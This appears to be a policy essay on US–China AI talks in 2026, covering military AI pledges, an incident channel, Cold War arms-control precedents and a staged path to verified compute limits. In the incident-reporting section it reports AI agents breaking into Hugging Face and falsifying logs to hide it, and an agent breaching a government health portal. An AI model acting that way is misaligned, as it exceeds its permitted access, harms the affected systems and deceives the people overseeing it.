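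Bessent's own account leaves much open to interpretation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said in the interview that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing its target. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under this version, a general could order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation would arguably satisfy both versions.

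| Step | Where it appears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Official accounts of the Lima meeting | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but nobody checks |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments' written lists | Exchanging views |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments' written lists | Setting it up, with no stated duty to report any particular incident |
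| Exchange of test methods (November 2026) | Bessent's speech | Nothing yet |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Unclear, and nobody checks |

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) calls the September steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid escalating by accident. She concludes that they are not arms control, because they don't restrain development and include no verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen understanding can also be described as a confidence-building measure.

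The two countries will soon have another chance to put more in writing. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi would meet within days, for the fourth time this year. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), which gives their officials a text to work on. But even modest texts take time, and the two militaries have still not finished an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing announced after the September visit, partly because American officials disagree about it.

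### What each side wants from the talks

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. But after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Bessent treats the American lead as a safety measure in itself. He says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which implies that slowing down would make the country less safe. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

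Not all American politicians agree with this. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Beijing talks more readily than Washington about shared rules but has shown no more interest in a slowdown. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Its proposals mostly concern how states use AI and who writes the rules. In 2021 it published a paper warning that military AI could deepen miscalculation between states, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Neither proposal would hold back Chinese laboratories. A slowdown now would also leave China behind while American chip controls continued. Still, Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist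 Party's security, which gives it a reason to fear uncontrolled systems whatever Washington does.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators work inside AI companies, companies coordinate the pace of development, and governments then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. American companies could take the second together, but Amodei argues that they could go only as far as their lead over China allows. Going further depends on the American and Chinese governments, and neither has taken up the idea.

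Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In remarks reported by VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. McGuire's explanation fits what both governments are doing now, but it may not if their calculations change. The Cold War is the best-documented example of rivals who moved from talks to limits.

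### From the Cuban missile crisis to SALT

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Official messages took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final reply read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments made an agreement that limited no weapons but set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which opened on 30 August.

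The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the two powers and Britain signed that same August, did impose a limit by banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered two or three. They solved the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and then finished the text in less than two weeks. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply. But the United States went on to carry out more tests than it had before the treaty, all of them underground. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

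Limits on the weapons themselves took much longer. The 1964 talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections, even though the hotline was already open. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and led to the first agreements in May 1972, including a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union, which had about a hundred land-based intercontinental missiles in 1963, had caught up. The freeze allowed it about 1,600, against 1,054 for the United States. Satellites had also removed the need for inspectors.

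The small steps of 1963 seem to have accompanied these limits more than caused them. The hotline cannot explain why the two sides agreed in 1972 but not in 1964, because it was in place in both years. Soviet parity and better satellites explain the difference much more easily. The test ban probably helped by showing that the rivals could keep a narrow promise, though it also showed that they would shift their efforts to whatever the treaty still allowed.

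The hotline was worth having anyway. American and Soviet leaders used it during the Middle East war of 1967, when their fleets were close together in the Mediterranean. An AI channel could be just as useful if both sides answer. Weisiger (2024) warns in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more China can show resolve by ignoring it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

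### When rivals become willing to negotiate

Weisiger argues that both sides gain by avoiding the harms of competition, but each also wants the best possible terms, and a government that looks eager to negotiate invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere. Leaders therefore hold back until the consequences of having no agreement frighten them, as happened with nuclear weapons after the Cuban crisis. Frightening events do not always have this effect. In 1983 the Soviet Union misread a NATO exercise, Able Archer, as possible preparation for an attack, and Weisiger doubts that this made either government much more open to arms control.

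The AI incidents of 2026 have been much smaller shocks. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The summit that produced the incident channel followed in September. The break-in may have added urgency to the talks, but it cannot have prompted them, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold them. It also did not persuade either government to consider limits.

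In her book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman looks for an explanation in domestic politics. Rivals usually expect the worst of each other, so they see little point in negotiating. She argues that a change of leader or other political upheaval makes a rival's future behaviour less certain, which gives the other government a reason to try a limited agreement with monitoring as a hedge, even though it still does not trust the rival. Gorbachev's rise fits this argument well, since the United States signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles less than three years after he took power.

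Her argument gives less reason to hope for an early deal with China. Xi has led the country since 2012, so Washington has little new uncertainty about who will make decisions in Beijing. Beijing faces more uncertainty about Washington, where a new president will take office in January 2029, and it might want written commitments before then. But political change can also end an arrangement, as happened with the Geneva channel, so both governments should give the work to permanent technical staff as well as to ministers.

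### A path in five stages

Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their treaty in stages from the present situation. One such path would start from what Washington and Beijing have already agreed:

| Stage | What a state reveals | What it can take back | What would justify going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident reports | That one of its developers lost control of a system, and how | Future reports | Each side has reported incidents that the other could confirm, including during a dispute |
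| 2. Shared test methods | Which dangers it can measure | Further exchanges, but not methods it has already shared | Both sides get similar results from the same model |
| 3. Declared data centres | Locations, numbers of chips and power supply | Updates, but not the locations | The lists match satellite images and chip sales |
| 4. Trial inspections | The inside of a few sites | Access, at any time | Inspectors find planted breaches in time for a response |
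| 5. Matched limits | Whether its training runs stay under the cap | The limit, after notice | Inspectors complete their work on both sides before each renewal |

Paul Triolo, who advises on China and technology at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before the United States and China can notify each other of serious AI incidents, both need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report them. The two governments could then agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

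The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold is the better starting point, because reporting minor incidents would give both governments practice without revealing much. If they reserved the channel for disasters, it might go unused for years, and neither would learn whether the other reported honestly.

The deadline should run from when a developer discovers that it was responsible. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI, by its own account, established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. First reports will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the rules should let a government correct them without penalty.

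A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim may not be able to tell which has happened. The rules could therefore require a state that reports an accident to shut the system down and help repair the damage. That would make the excuse less attractive to a state that meant to attack. Sisson adds that word should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects the control of nuclear weapons.

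**Shared test methods.** The two governments should share their procedures for testing AI models, and Bessent already expects an exchange of this kind. They should keep the test questions secret, because a developer that had them could train its model to pass. Testers in each country could separately examine the same freely downloadable model and then compare results. If one team found that the model could help build a weapon and the other did not, they would have a specific disagreement to investigate, and neither country would have exposed its best system.

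Each government is less likely to cheat on later limits if both first agree about the danger. The most realistic short-term goal, according to Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, quoted by VOA, is a conversation about how each country views the risks. Joint tests would give the two sides some evidence to discuss, but would not settle the matter, because neither side will hand over the models that worry governments most.

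**Declared data centres.** The lists should begin with sites so large that the other side's satellites can already see them. This stage would still be harder for China, because an honest list might include chips that reached the country illegally. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that American officials are investigating possible smuggling of AI chips. Beijing would have little reason to declare such chips unless Washington promised not to use the list to punish buyers or sellers.

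Location alone is also a poor guide to who controls computing power. Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries, which is why the new American rules cover remote access. Each government would therefore have to declare the computing power its companies rent abroad as well as the data centres on its own territory. A government cannot undo revealing where a large data centre is, because moving the site is not practical. A promise not to attack declared sites should therefore take effect on the day the governments exchange their lists.

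The United States and China could hold trial inspections, with each government choosing the first of its own sites to be inspected and letting the other pick the next from its list. These trials would test the inspectors rather than the host. The host would start an undeclared training run without telling the inspectors when, and both sides would record how long the inspectors took to find it. They could also compare what the inspectors learned with what the host had hoped to protect. A few trials would provide measurements to replace some of the assumptions about detection and cost in Gan's model. If the inspectors repeatedly missed the undeclared run, the governments should improve their inspection methods before agreeing to any limit that depends on those methods.

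**Matched limits.** The first common cap should be loose enough that inspectors can check compliance using the methods that worked in the trials. It would restrain little at first, but the parties could tighten it as their measurements improved.

Washington and Moscow took almost nine years to get from the hotline to SALT. If each of the first four stages took a year, matched limits would begin at the end of 2030. By then, at the growth rate in Gan's example, total computing power would be 256 times as large as it is now. The stages therefore have to overlap. Engineers could prepare trial inspections while diplomats negotiated the incident threshold, since testing equipment at one site does not commit anyone to a cap.

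Even with overlapping stages, governments could still treat each small step as a substitute for the next. The leading state has the most to gain from this, because it can keep developing AI while the talks make it look cooperative. The two governments should set a date for deciding on each new stage and publish their reasons if they decide to wait. These dates would not force either government to accept a limit, but they would show whether the talks were leading to one.

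### Other states and the United Nations

The United States and China could carry out the first two stages alone. But AI incidents can also affect other countries, as Australia's health portal shows, so the two powers should share relevant reports with any government whose systems are involved. From the third stage, they would need help from states that host rented data centres and states that make chips or chipmaking machines.

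In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can inspect a laboratory or impose a limit. The panel could still help with the second stage by publishing its own assessments of test methods, independent of Washington and Beijing. The Global Dialogue would let other governments question the two powers about incidents and the progress of their talks.

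Negotiating the limits themselves at the United Nations is less promising, given Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" and the number of governments that would have to agree on a text. The Partial Test Ban Treaty offers a better model. Three governments negotiated it, then opened it to all states, and about a hundred others signed within months.
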